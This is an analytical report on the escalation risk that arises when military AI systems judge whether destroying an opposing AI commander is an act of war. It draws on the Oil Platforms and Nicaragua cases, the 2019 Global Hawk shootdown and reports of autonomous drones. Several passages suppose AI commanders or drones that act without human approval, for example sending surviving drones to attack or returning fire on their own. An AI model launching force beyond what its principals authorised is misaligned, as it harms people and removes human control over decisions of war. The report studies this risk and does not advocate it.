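# Escalation risk when military AI judges whether destroying an opposing AI is an act of war

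## What is being judged, and who judges it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to plan operations, find targets and interpret an opponent's actions. An AI system on one side may therefore have to interpret an attack on, or by, an AI system on the other. Destroying such a system, or the machines it directs, can be anything from a minor loss of equipment to the start of a war, and the wreckage may look the same in either case. The danger is that the software classifies a small loss as a grave one, and that it, or the officers who rely on it, respond with more force than the event warranted. Hardly anyone has studied this exact problem, so most of the evidence comes from analogous cases, such as damaged ships, downed drones and nuclear command systems.

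Suppose two states dispute a stretch of coast but are not at war. One of them has parked an uncrewed armoured truck a few kilometres inland. The truck houses an AI commander, an AI system that directs other military units or advises human officers on how to direct them and how to respond to an opponent. This one directs about a hundred surveillance drones, its subordinate units. That number is realistic. A writer in Small Wars Journal notes that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, found that one person could control 110 drones, and that China soon announced a figure of 200. One night the other state destroys the truck with a missile, killing nobody. Some of the drones land, some fly home, and a few keep following their last instructions, which take them towards the other state's ships.

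Both sides' systems now have to classify the event. The attacker's software correctly logs the loss of one uncrewed vehicle and no casualties. The owner's backup software, also correctly, logs a sudden loss of its view of the coast, in a pattern that matches the start of an offensive.

### Five questions

The right response depends on what the attack destroyed, who owned it, who ordered the attack, whether they meant to do it, and how the owner will respond. A mistake about any one of these can produce an excessive response even if the system is right about the other four. If a system judges each one correctly nine times in ten, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right only about 59 percent of the time.

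The severity of the loss depends partly on the truck's function. *Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, divides a military "battle network" into layers for sensing, processing, communicating, deciding and striking. The truck belongs to the deciding layer, which makes it worth far more than its price. But if a copy of the same software is running somewhere else, the owner has lost little, and a response suited to a blinding attack would be far too large. An American system would still have some reason to see any hit on a command vehicle as part of a larger plan, since China's strategy, according to CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, is to disrupt American decision networks with cyber, electronic and long-range strikes. The attacker, in contrast, could underestimate the damage. If its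 software only counts trucks, it may destroy several more before anyone notices that the other side can no longer see.

Ownership can also be unclear. A truck on a disputed coast might belong to the army, an ally, a militia or a private contractor. If a state mistakes a contractor's destroyed truck for its army's, it may retaliate for an attack on its armed forces that never happened. A machine's components are a poor guide to who owns it. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that a Russian drone that killed three people in Ukraine in July 2026 ran on an Nvidia minicomputer, which is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets.

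Attribution means establishing which state, organisation or person is responsible for an act. Even when the owner knows which country the missile came from, somebody still has to establish who gave the order to fire. It may have come from the head of government, from a local officer who exceeded his instructions, or from a third party with access to the launcher's software. If the owner's system assumes that every launch was a government decision, it will recommend punishing the government for a local officer's mistake. That assumption also gives a third party an easy way to start fighting between the two states.

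Intent is harder still to judge, because a machine can do something that nobody chose. The operators of the Russian drone had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. "Who intended those deaths?" asks Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, noting that the operators had selected a category of target, not a victim. Similarly, the crew that fired at the coast may have aimed at a radar next to the truck. If the truck's owner treats the miss as deliberate, it will punish the other state for a decision that state never made. But a state that did mean to hit the truck has good reason to call it an accident, so the owner cannot simply accept that explanation.

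The last question, how the owner will respond, requires a forecast and matters most to the attacker. If the attacker's system predicts heavy retaliation, it has reason to recommend striking first at whatever would carry it out. But the forecast may have no reliable basis. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 monograph from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, observes that US leaders themselves often cannot know how they would respond to an unfamiliar attack, such as the destruction of American satellites, until it happens.

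*Algorithmic Stability*, a CSIS study based on wargames, is more reassuring. It suggests that a model trained on past data should seldom predict war, because war is rare. Its example is an increase in surveillance flights, for which there are a great many precedents. There are no recorded attacks on AI commanders, so the rarity of war is a weaker guide to how to interpret such an attack.

### "Act of war", use of force and armed attack

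"Act of war" is a political phrase that leaders use to express outrage or to prepare the public for a military response. The phrase had some legal use when a declaration of war still changed the legal relations between two states, but it has no settled meaning in international law today, and the UN Charter of 1945 does not contain it.

Lawyers ask two narrower questions: whether there was a use of force, which Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits between states, and whether there was an armed attack, which gives a state the right to use force in self-defence under Article 51. A missile that destroys a military truck on another state's territory is very probably a use of force. Whether it is an armed attack is much less certain, because the International Court of Justice reserves that term for the gravest uses of force, a test it applied to damaged ships in the Oil Platforms case. A state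 can therefore suffer an unlawful use of force and still have no right to respond with force. A system with a single category called "act of war" cannot represent that situation.

The legal position also changes once the two states are fighting. A command vehicle is then an ordinary military target, and destroying it does not start a war, though it can still escalate the existing one.

### Escalation and thresholds

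Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. A threshold is a line between kinds of action, and crossing it is expected to bring a stronger response. Both definitions follow *Dangerous Thresholds*, which stresses that thresholds exist only in the minds of the people involved.

The amount of damage is a weak guide to where a threshold lies. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 caused more death and destruction than the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, but leaders in both countries saw Hiroshima as the start of a new phase of the war. By contrast, the American submarine campaign against Japanese merchant shipping grew from almost nothing until it had ruined the Japanese economy, without any single step that looked like a fundamental change. By the same reasoning, the loss of one unoccupied truck could cross a threshold that the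 loss of forty drones might not.

Some thresholds look much the same to everyone, such as the first use of nuclear weapons, but others are visible to only one side. In 1995, late in NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb Army, the US Navy fired Tomahawk cruise missiles at an air-defence target in western Bosnia. NATO's planners had picked the missile because it suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first cruise missiles of the campaign and concluded that NATO had stepped up the war.

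That was inadvertent escalation, because the side that acted did so deliberately but did not expect the other side to see the act as crossing a line. Accidental escalation results from an act that nobody in authority intended, such as when a crew bombs the wrong target, strays over a border or fires without permission. RAND's analysts recommend clarifying thresholds on all sides to prevent inadvertent escalation, and training, suitable rules of engagement and firm control of one's own forces to prevent accidental escalation.

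Weapons that choose their own targets blur the distinction between inadvertent and accidental escalation. If an officer orders a strike on a truck carrying an AI commander, believing it is only equipment, and the owner treats the strike as the start of a war, the escalation is inadvertent. If a software fault launches the missile, the escalation is accidental. The distinction is less clear if the officer deliberately launches a drone with permission to attack any military vehicle, without knowing that it will find the truck carrying the AI commander.

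Neither kind of escalation has to end in war. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, argues that provocative incidents can escalate a crisis but that truly inadvertent wars are rare, because very few have broken out without policymakers' authorisation (CNAS 2024). This is a serious objection to the more alarming scenarios, but it rests on crises in which people both interpreted the incidents and decided whether to authorise war.

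### Military AI in command roles by late 2026

The best-documented command software is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up the choice of targets. A senior Pentagon official put its users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Another said it had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day, during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran.

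CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, describes Maven as a tool for intelligence and targeting that does not plan missions or direct thousands of drones in real time. It rates Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, more highly for running large numbers of drones, and reports that Russia is building an equivalent called Svod. The Pentagon wants to go further. Its AI strategy of January 2026 includes an "Agent Network" project to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. There is less information about China, but two advocates of faster American adoption, whose views appear in The Washington Times (2026), warn that China's military is reorganising around "command brains".

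On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer responsible for building up the American stock of uncrewed systems. The command is not yet operating. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a target of 1 October 2027 for its initial operations and notes that a new unified combatant command needs authorisation from Congress.

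Drones that pick their own targets have developed faster than institutions have adapted to them. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage of the July drone and others believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. If they are right, the drone had no human in the loop, meaning that no person had to approve the target before it could attack. Ukraine is a party to the war, but it bases its claim on physical evidence.

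There is less evidence for an earlier Ukrainian test near Bakhmut. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy says that his quadcopters flew to the front, switched to an AI mode and attacked whatever they found in a set area. According to his account in InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), piloted drones later found a couple of dead Russian soldiers there. Bondar and Mande, writing before the news of the July drone, state that nobody has fielded complete autonomy in a drone, but later state that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Reports published since then favour the second statement.

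### Systems that advise and systems that act

An AI commander can either advise or act. An advising system reports to an officer that the loss of the truck looks like the start of an offensive, and the officer decides what to do. An acting system sends the remaining drones to attack. The usual terms do not separate the two well. There is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, as Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 counts a weapon as autonomous if, once active, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. People usually apply that test to the drone or the missile. Bondar and Mande want it to cover command software as well, since targets are increasingly chosen there. Under their definition, the AI in the truck could itself count as a weapon.

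INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the US National Defense University, offers a more practical approach, which is to specify which of a system's functions are autonomous, and within what limits, instead of calling the whole system autonomous. According to the Ukrainian account, the July drone chose its final target itself, but people had chosen the type of target and launched the drone. Maven combines data on its own, but others do the firing.

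A system that acts on its own may leave no room for judgment at the time of an attack. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, imagines a naval blockade of autonomous weapons with orders to attack any foreign vessel that comes within a set distance. Humans made that decision beforehand, so distance is the only test of whether a ship is treated as hostile. Sacks considers this fairly stable if the weapons work predictably and the approaching side knows that they do. If neither condition holds, both sides have to guess how the weapons will behave.

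No public report up to December 2026 shows a state letting an AI decide whether the country is at war. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* doubts that any senior leader would hand over all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis. A draft US defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June 2026 would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would still allow AI to choose nuclear targets.

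Software influences the decision even when a person has the final say. The officer who hears that an offensive may have begun did not see the truck explode. He sees on a screen the evidence that software has already sorted, and he may have only a few minutes to decide. Human approval can be a weak check under these conditions, as a near miss with a Chinese ship showed in 2026.

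## The Oil Platforms case: when one damaged ship can justify force

The International Court of Justice has never ruled on an attack against an uncrewed vehicle or an AI commander. The nearest precedent is its *Case Concerning Oil Platforms* (2003), in which the judges had to decide whether a missile that hit a tanker and a mine that damaged a warship gave the United States the right to attack Iranian installations. Both ships had crews, so the case applies to the destroyed truck only by analogy. But the mine exploded with nobody present to fire it, and the judges had to work out whose it was.

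Iran and Iraq were at war from 1980 to 1988, and from 1984 the fighting spread to merchant ships in the Persian Gulf. Kuwait asked for protection, and the United States put 11 ships under its own flag and began escorting them in July 1987. On 16 October 1987 a missile hit one of them, the tanker Sea Isle City, near Kuwait's harbour and injured six of the crew. Three days later four American destroyers attacked Iran's Reshadat oil complex, after warning the people on it by radio.

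On 14 April 1988 a mine in international waters near Bahrain damaged the American warship USS Samuel B. Roberts and injured ten sailors. Four days later US forces attacked two more Iranian oil complexes, Salman and Nasr. The attacks were part of Operation Praying Mantis, in which US forces also destroyed two Iranian frigates. Both times the United States told the UN Security Council that it had acted in self-defence under Article 51.

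Iran sued the United States in 1992 under a 1955 treaty that guaranteed freedom of commerce between them. The treaty allowed exceptions for measures necessary to protect a party's essential security interests, and the judges interpreted that exception in line with the general law on force, which led them to rule on self-defence. According to the International Court of Justice's press release of 6 November 2003, they held by 14 votes to 2 that the American attacks were not justified but had not broken the commerce clause either. This was because the Reshadat platforms were already out of action, and an American embargo had stopped the oil trade before the attacks on Salman and Nasr. Neither country received compensation.

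*The Oil Platforms Case*, an academic study, concludes that the Court should not have handled the case as it did, and that its treatment of self-defence was inadequate. Von Carlowitz, who had been one of Iran's lawyers in the case, describes the ruling in *Interpreting Self-Defense Restrictively* as the third in a series of decisions that interpret the right to use force narrowly.

### Why the evidence did not tie Iran to the attacks

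The United States had to prove that Iran fired the missile. Iran denied it and suggested that Iraq had fired it to draw other countries into the war. The Court did not have to decide which country was responsible, because the American claim would fail if the evidence against Iran was insufficient.

The United States had plenty of evidence, but it was indirect. It had images of missile sites on the Fao peninsula, which Iran had captured from Iraq, but the judges found the images too unclear. It also had an analysis of fragments from similar missiles, but no fragment of the missile that hit the tanker. A Kuwaiti officer testified that he had seen the missile pass overhead, but he made his statement ten years later and had seen neither the launch nor the impact. He had also signed an Arabic version that left out the missile's direction.

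Shipping publications had also blamed Iran, but the judges gave this little weight because they could not tell where the publications got their information. They repeated a warning from an earlier case that many reports of a fact may all come from one source, in which case they are worth no more than that source.

The same warning applies to software that combines intelligence from many feeds. Suppose two suspects are equally likely, and each report naming one of them is right 80 percent of the time. If six independent reports name the same suspect, the probability that this suspect is guilty is more than 99.9 percent, but if all six are copies of one report, it is still 80 percent. A system that cannot trace where its reports came from cannot distinguish the two cases.

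The evidence about the mine was better. American, Belgian and Dutch forces found other mines nearby with Iranian serial numbers, which matched those of mines aboard the Iran Ajr, an Iranian vessel that US forces had boarded the previous year. Serial numbers can show whose stock a mine came from, but not who laid it. Because both Iran and Iraq were laying mines at the time, the judges called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

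The International Court of Justice had reached the opposite result about a different set of mines in 1986, in Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua. Those mines had exploded in and around Nicaraguan ports. President Reagan had said on television that Nicaraguan rebels planted them, but the Court held the United States responsible. It found that the president had authorised a government agency to lay the mines, and that the agency paid and instructed the people who laid them, while American agents supervised. Investigators examining a destroyed AI commander may likewise learn more about who was responsible from an intercepted order than from the wreckage.

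A court can take years over such questions, while the United States responded to the missile in three days and to the mine in four. That may be too little time for any government to meet a courtroom standard, but the United States chose when to respond, and a few more weeks might have produced evidence such as missile fragments.

### How grave an attack has to be

Proof that Iran laid the mine would not have been enough, because the attack also had to be grave. The distinction between an armed attack and a less grave use of force comes from the Nicaragua case, which arose from American support for the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The United States said it was defending El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica against Nicaragua. The Court replied that other countries may use force on a victim's behalf only in response to an armed attack. It declined to decide exactly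 what the victim itself may do in response to less grave force.

The test for an armed attack is the "scale and effects" of the operation. In the judges' example, a state that sends armed bands across a border commits an armed attack if the same operation by regular troops would have been one, rather than a mere "frontier incident". Arming rebels can be an unlawful use of force, but it is not an armed attack. Giving them money is unlawful interference but not a use of force. The Court set no minimum number of deaths or cost of damage, so a programmer has no figure to copy into a classifier.

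The Court's statement about the Samuel B. Roberts is the closest it has come to a rule for a single machine. It did not exclude the possibility that the mining of one military vessel might be enough to trigger the right of self-defence, but it did not hold that one mined ship is enough. The judges looked at all the circumstances, including their doubts about who had laid the mine, and decided that the United States had not shown an armed attack. A system would therefore misstate the law if it treated damage to a warship as always an armed attack or never one.

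The United States also argued that the incidents formed a pattern that made each one more serious, an argument lawyers call the accumulation of events. Besides the attack on the Sea Isle City, it listed mines that had damaged two ships, the Bridgeton and the Texaco Caribbean, shots at American helicopters, and minelaying by the Iran Ajr. The judges found that the Texaco Caribbean was American-owned but did not fly the American flag, that there was no persuasive evidence of the shots, and that nobody had shown the mines were meant for American ships in particular. They then assumed, for the sake of argument, that Iran was responsible for all the incidents, and held that these did not seem to be an armed attack "even taken cumulatively".

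That phrase suggests that small attacks could add up to an armed attack in some other case. The Nicaragua judgment contains a similar hint, because the Court knew too little about some Nicaraguan border incursions to decide whether they amounted to an armed attack "singly or collectively". In both cases the Court considered the incidents together but did not find that they amounted to an armed attack. For a state that loses one drone a week, whether small attacks can add up is probably the most important open question in the law. If the state uses software to keep the tally, the software should count an incident only after someone has established who was responsible and whom they were attacking.

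The judges' remarks about aim create a problem for autonomous weapons. They reasoned that a missile fired from more than 100 kilometres away could not have been aimed at the Sea Isle City, and that its operators had programmed it to hit something in Kuwaiti waters. By the same reasoning, a state that launches a drone to attack any military vehicle in an area could deny that it had attacked the state that owned the vehicle. This defence was somewhat plausible in the Gulf, where Iran was at war with Iraq and ships from many countries were passing through, but it would be much weaker on a coast where only one state has vehicles.

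Even after an armed attack, a state may use only force that is necessary and proportionate. The United States asked for some discretion if it had acted in good faith, but the Court held that the requirement of necessity is strict and objective. It noted that the United States had repeatedly complained to Iran about minelaying but never about military activity on the platforms, which suggested that it had not seen attacking them as necessary. One platform was not in the original plan and was attacked only as a "target of opportunity".

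The judges thought the October 1987 attack might have been proportionate if the other conditions had been met. They found Operation Praying Mantis a disproportionate response to an unidentified party's mining of one warship, which did not sink and on which nobody died. They also insisted on judging the operation as a whole, including its attacks on frigates. A planning system that checks each proposed strike separately could approve every one and still produce a disproportionate response.

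### When an act belongs to a state

Nicaragua also blamed the United States for killings and kidnappings by the contras. The Court agreed that American authorities had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the main contra force. It held that this support did not by itself make the United States responsible for the contras' crimes, even if it included helping to select targets and plan operations. Nicaragua had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the crimes took place. The United States was still responsible for its own support to the contras.

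The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, brought such rules together in its Articles on state responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them heavily. Under Article 4, whatever a state organ, such as the armed forces, does in its official capacity is an act of the state. Under Article 7, this remains true even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys orders. Under Article 8, a private person's conduct is an act of the state only if that person was in fact acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Eatwell's *State Responsibility for the Unlawful Conduct of Armed Groups* treats effective control as the test for applying Article 8.

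A state is responsible if its naval officer fires at the truck, even against orders, and the truck's owner does not have to prove that any minister knew. But if a militia fires an identical missile supplied by the same state, the owner has to prove that the state instructed the militia or controlled that operation.

Legal responsibility is weak evidence of what a government intended, so a system needs to record "this state is responsible" and "this government decided to attack" as separate findings.

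The Articles were written for people and organisations, not drones. The most natural interpretation is that a drone is equipment, so its conduct is attributed to whoever operates it. The state would then be responsible for its navy's malfunctioning drone under Article 4, although it could still argue that an unintended strike is not an armed attack. Responsibility is harder to establish when a state's AI commander chooses targets for a militia's drones. Choosing targets was not enough to establish state responsibility in the Nicaragua case, so that state might escape responsibility unless its software also controlled the launch.

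### The American view and the reply

American government lawyers hold that any unlawful use of force can give the victim state a right to respond with force. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, argued in 2012 that self-defence "potentially applies against any illegal use of force". The Defense Department repeated this in its 2015 law of war manual, according to Lawfare's *Cyber Operations and the New Defense Department Law of War Manual*. On this view, the owner of the truck could respond with force whether or not the attack was grave, though the response would still have to be necessary and proportionate. Delahunty describes the United States as broadening the right of self-defence while the Court narrows it.

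Zweifach (2013), in *Plugging the Gap*, replies that the American position violates international law, whether or not it is sensible policy, because it ignores the difference between a use of force and an armed attack. But Zweifach admits that this distinction leaves a "force gap", in which a state may suffer violence and have no lawful military response. Beer (2020), in *Regulating Armed Reprisals*, would change the rule, arguing that proportional reprisals have a high potential to deter small attacks. In his separate opinion in the Oil Platforms case, Judge Bruno Simma proposed a compromise that would allow limited defensive force against attacks below the armed-attack threshold.

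This dispute matters more when the targets are machines, because an attack that kills nobody is especially likely to fall into the gap. Under the Court's rule, an opponent can destroy one empty truck after another and face no lawful military response until the incidents add up, if they ever do, whereas the American rule may allow a response to the first. If both sides use the American rule and each considers the other's strikes unlawful, each strike justifies the next, and two automated systems could go through several rounds before a lawyer reviewed the first. The Court's rule seems better at preventing escalation, and the American rule better at discouraging small attacks.

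### Three targets

Damage to an uncrewed vehicle is the weakest basis for claiming an armed attack. The Samuel B. Roberts was a crewed warship that was severely damaged, with ten sailors injured, and the judges still left open whether this was an armed attack. The vehicle owner's lawyers could point out that the Court referred to a "military vessel" without mentioning a crew. Even if they won that argument, the absence of deaths would count against a large response, as it did with Praying Mantis.

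If a missile destroys a staffed military AI command centre and kills the people inside, there is a strong case that the strike is an armed attack. An attack that switches off the software but leaves the building standing is harder to classify. The most developed recent scholarship on such attacks concerns cyber operations and applies to uncrewed systems only by analogy. Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, report that a growing number of states apply the scale-and-effects test to cyber operations, and that France accepts that a cyber operation can be a use of force without causing physical damage.

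States judge such cases by factors such as the severity and immediacy of the effects, the military character of the operation and the nature of the target. Only severity can be decisive on its own. Schmitt and Pakkam note that governments choose different factors and sometimes add their own, so there is no agreed test. The loss of a command centre would rank high on military character, but its severity would depend on whether a backup took over, which the attacker may not know.

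One problem with a civilian data centre that also runs military software is whether an attack on it counts as an attack on the state. If a missile destroys a centre on the state's own territory, private ownership probably makes little difference. If the centre is in another country, the example of the Texaco Caribbean suggests that American ownership alone would not make its loss an attack on the United States. The economic damage might matter too. Norway holds that digital sabotage with widespread economic effects may be a use of force, while the Netherlands only declines to rule it out.

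The other problem is whether a state that has suffered an armed attack may strike the data centre in response. The oil platforms are a close analogy. The United States argued that Iran used them to gather intelligence on passing ships and relay military communications, and it produced documents from one complex to support this. Iran admitted to a limited military presence but called it defensive. The Court declined to treat the platforms as military installations because it was not convinced that their military role was significant enough. A state that bombs a data centre because an AI commander may be running there would probably need better evidence than the United States had. It would also help if the state had already protested about the building's military use, since the United States had not complained about the platforms and the Court counted this against it.

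### What a machine could establish

Software is suited to much of the factual work in these cases because it can compare missile tracks or serial numbers far faster than people can, but the conclusions that determine whether force is lawful differ in kind from this factual work.

| Question | What software could establish | What needs legal judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | What stopped working, how many people were hurt, whether a backup is running | Whether the scale and effects are grave enough for an armed attack |
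| Ownership | Registration, flag, location, who uses the equipment | Whether the loss of private property is an attack on the state |
| Origin | Launch point, weapon type, matching serial numbers | Whether the evidence proves a state's responsibility |
| Control | Who sent commands, who paid or supplied the attackers | Whether the attackers were a state organ or under effective control |
| Aim | Programmed target area, other possible targets nearby | Whether the attack was directed at this state |
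| Earlier incidents | Dates, places, and which reports share a source | Whether the incidents may be added together |
| Response | Expected damage, available alternatives, past protests | Whether the response is necessary and proportionate |

Software can assign a probability to anything in the right-hand column, but that number would be a prediction, based on very few cases, of what judges might decide.

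Forces can also start shooting before anyone considers these questions. Trumbull's *The Basis of Unit Self-Defense and Implications for the Use of Force* explains that militaries around the world recognise a right of "unit self-defence", under which personnel may, and sometimes must, use force to protect themselves and their units against attack. *War Powers far from a Hot Battlefield* (2019) warns that a broad use of this right could lower the gravity threshold for self-defence by the state as a whole. The right exists to protect troops, and an uncrewed truck carries none. If a state still programs its drones to defend one another in the same way, the loss of one drone could start an exchange of fire that no government had decided on.

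## Drones shot down or seized by rival states

Governments have often lost drones to rivals they were not at war with, and their responses show how they treat an attack that kills nobody. Most of these drones collected information and none directed other units, so they are more like an AI commander's subordinate units than the commander itself. In the best-documented case, on 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large unarmed surveillance aircraft controlled from the ground. The United States had left the nuclear agreement with Iran the year before and tightened its sanctions, and it blamed Iran for damaging two tankers a week before the shootdown.

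### Two accounts of one missile

The two governments agreed that an Iranian missile had hit the drone, and they gave the same time. U.S. Central Command (2019) put it at about 11:35 p.m. GMT on 19 June, which is 4:05 a.m. in Iran, the time given in the Iranian ambassador's letter to the UN. The governments disagreed about most other things. The American version below comes mainly from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Iran Shoots Down U.S. Global Hawk Operating in International Airspace*, and the Iranian version from the letter and other statements collected by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP).

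| | United States | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 34 km from the nearest Iranian land, never in Iranian airspace | In Iranian airspace, near Kouh-e Mobarak |
| Conduct | Watching the area after the tanker attacks | Spying with its identification equipment off, despite repeated radio warnings |
| Wreckage | Fell into international waters | Fell into Iranian waters, where Iran recovered parts |
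| Legal claim | An unprovoked attack | A breach of Article 2(4) by the United States, and an Iranian response under Article 51 |

A state's airspace extends over its territorial sea, up to 12 nautical miles (22 km) from the coast. Iran's coordinates put the drone eight miles from the coast, according to press reports quoted in Outside the Beltway's *U.S. Was Poised To Strike Iran Last Night, Then Trump Pulled Back*. The two positions are only about 20 km apart, roughly two minutes' flight for a Global Hawk.

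Both sides' accounts were open to doubt. Roque, in *US confirms Poseidon was close to Global Hawk downed by Iran*, points out that Iran's foreign minister published one set of coordinates and then a map with different ones. President Trump said the American position was "documented scientifically", according to the White House transcript. But Horton (2019), in *White House*, quotes a New York Times report in which a senior official said there was concern inside the government that the drone or another American aircraft had entered Iranian airspace. The official said this doubt was one reason Trump called off a strike on Iran.

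The other American aircraft was a P-8, a crewed patrol plane. On 21 June General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the aerospace force of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, said his forces could have shot it down and killed the 35 people on board. He said they had fired at the drone instead to send a warning, and *Iran Chose To Take Out Drone Instead of Manned Navy Jet* (2019) reports that he said Iran wanted to avoid all-out war.

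An American official confirmed to Browne and Bozorgmehr (2019, *Iran said it could have shot down a US plane*) that a P-8 had been in the area but said it was in international airspace. The P-8 normally carries a crew of eight or nine, and Roque gives its maximum as 20, so the general was right about the aircraft and almost certainly wrong about the number of people aboard. The plane's presence does not prove that Iran chose to spare it, and the general had an obvious reason to make the shootdown look restrained.

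### Who gave the order, and why

The Revolutionary Guards quickly said they had shot down the drone, and nobody disputed who owned it. People disagreed about who had ordered the attack and what they intended. On 20 June Trump told reporters he found it hard to believe the attack was intentional, and that somebody "loose and stupid" might have done it. The same day Lieutenant General Joseph Guastella, who commanded American air forces in the region, called the shootdown an attempt to disrupt American surveillance.

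Trump's theory contradicted his own government's conclusions, according to The Washington Post's *Trump struggles to balance looking tough on Iran* (2019). But some analysts also suspected a semi-rogue move by the Guards, who do not always coordinate with Iran's political leaders, and an American official told Time that the Guards and the political leaders might not share a strategy.

A day later Trump changed his mind. He said in The American Presidency Project's *Interview with Chuck Todd of NBC News* (2019) that he thought the Iranians had acted on purpose and had known the aircraft was empty, because they understood how hard he would hit them for a crewed one. On 22 June Hajizadeh made a similar allowance for the Americans, suggesting that "a general or some operators" might have been behind their intrusion.

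These remarks may have been sincere, but they were also useful, because a leader who blames an officer on the other side can hold back without seeming to tolerate an attack by that officer's government. Software that recorded only Iran's legal responsibility for the missile would have omitted the distinction between officer and government that gave both leaders a way to avoid escalation.

The loudest dispute was about where the drone had been, which the five questions do not cover. When a system judges the loss of a machine that moves, it also needs to determine whether the machine had a right to be where it was.

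### The cancelled strike

Trump's advisers met four times on 20 June, beginning at 7 a.m., according to a Washington Post account based on more than 25 interviews and reprinted by the NZ Herald. Later that morning he allowed the Pentagon to prepare strikes. Officials said he had already heard the Pentagon's estimate of up to 150 Iranian casualties. He cancelled the strikes at about 7 p.m., two hours before they were due.

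Trump gave a different account, tweeting that he had stopped an attack on three sites ten minutes before it was due to start, after a general told him that 150 people would die. In the NBC interview he said that officers had come to him about half an hour before the start, that no aircraft had taken off and that he had never given a final order. He considered 150 deaths out of proportion to the loss of an "unmanned drone". *'How Many People Will Be Killed?'* (Lemire, Mascaro and Riechmann, 2019), which draws on conversations with more than a dozen people, likewise reports that his last question before the decision was about casualties.

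The memoirs of two Trump officials add to the confusion. John Bolton, then national security adviser, wrote that "someone unnamed" had given Trump the figure, as quoted in The Nation's *John Bolton Is a Terrorist in Pinstripes*. Bolton wanted the strike and called the cancellation the most irrational thing he had seen any president do. According to the Iran Times (2022), Mark Esper, who was about to become acting defence secretary, wrote that the Pentagon had marked which options would probably cause casualties, and that Trump approved the one likely to cause the most.

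Trump said he learned the crucial number at the last minute, while his officials said he had known it for most of the day. Shear, Cooper and Schmitt reported at the time, in *Trump Stopped Strike on Iran Because It Was 'Not Proportionate'*, that it was unclear why he would have received it so late. The officials' version has better support because Esper's memoir fits the Post's interviews, although both men had fallen out with Trump before they wrote and most of the Post's sources were anonymous. If that version is correct, knowing the number did not lead Trump to stop the strike until he asked for it again in the evening. Officials also said the number was the top of a range, so Trump might have decided differently if a briefer had given him the middle.

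One piece of information certainly came late. Hajizadeh published his claim about sparing the P-8 on the Friday, after Trump had cancelled the strike.

### The cyber operation

Trump authorised a cyberattack on Iran as he stopped the strike, according to press reports summarised by Axios (2019). Kannan (2019) compared the coverage in *What Really Happened in the Cyber Command Action Against Iran?* and concluded that there were probably three operations. One hit computers that the Revolutionary Guards used to control rocket and missile launches. Another hit software that an Iranian intelligence group used to track tankers, and the third hit the communications of Kata'ib Hezbollah, an Iranian-backed militia.

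The Pentagon refused to discuss any of this. Iranian and American officials disagreed about what had worked, and each government had a motive for its version. Iran's communications minister said that the Americans had not carried out a successful attack, according to the Crisis Group. Two months later, American officials told The New York Times that an attack on 20 June had damaged a database used to plan tanker attacks and that Iran was still trying to recover the information, according to Agence France-Presse's *NYT* (2019).

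The attack on the launch computers is the part of the episode closest to an attack on an AI commander. It targeted a system that directs weapons, nobody is known to have died, and Iran could deny that anything had happened. Trump evidently saw it as milder than bombing three sites. Iran could reasonably have seen it as more threatening, because an attacker would want to disable missile launchers just before an air strike, and one had been only hours away. Iran may not have known how badly its system was damaged, since, as The New York Times noted, the real test would be to try to fire a missile.

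### What software would have made of the price and location

No automated system judged the shootdown, so we can only reason about what one would have concluded. Suppose such a system had received only the drone's price and location. The price was uncertain. Lin-Greenberg (2022) gives $130 million in *Wargame of Drones*, while others at the time said $200 million.

With the American coordinates, the software would have recorded an unprovoked attack on equipment worth $130 million, and might well have recommended destroying Iranian equipment of about the same value. With the Iranian coordinates, which were 20 km away, it would have recorded the loss of a trespassing spy aircraft, and might have recommended no response. In either case, it would have had no basis for cancelling a strike because of 150 deaths, since it had no information about deaths on either side.

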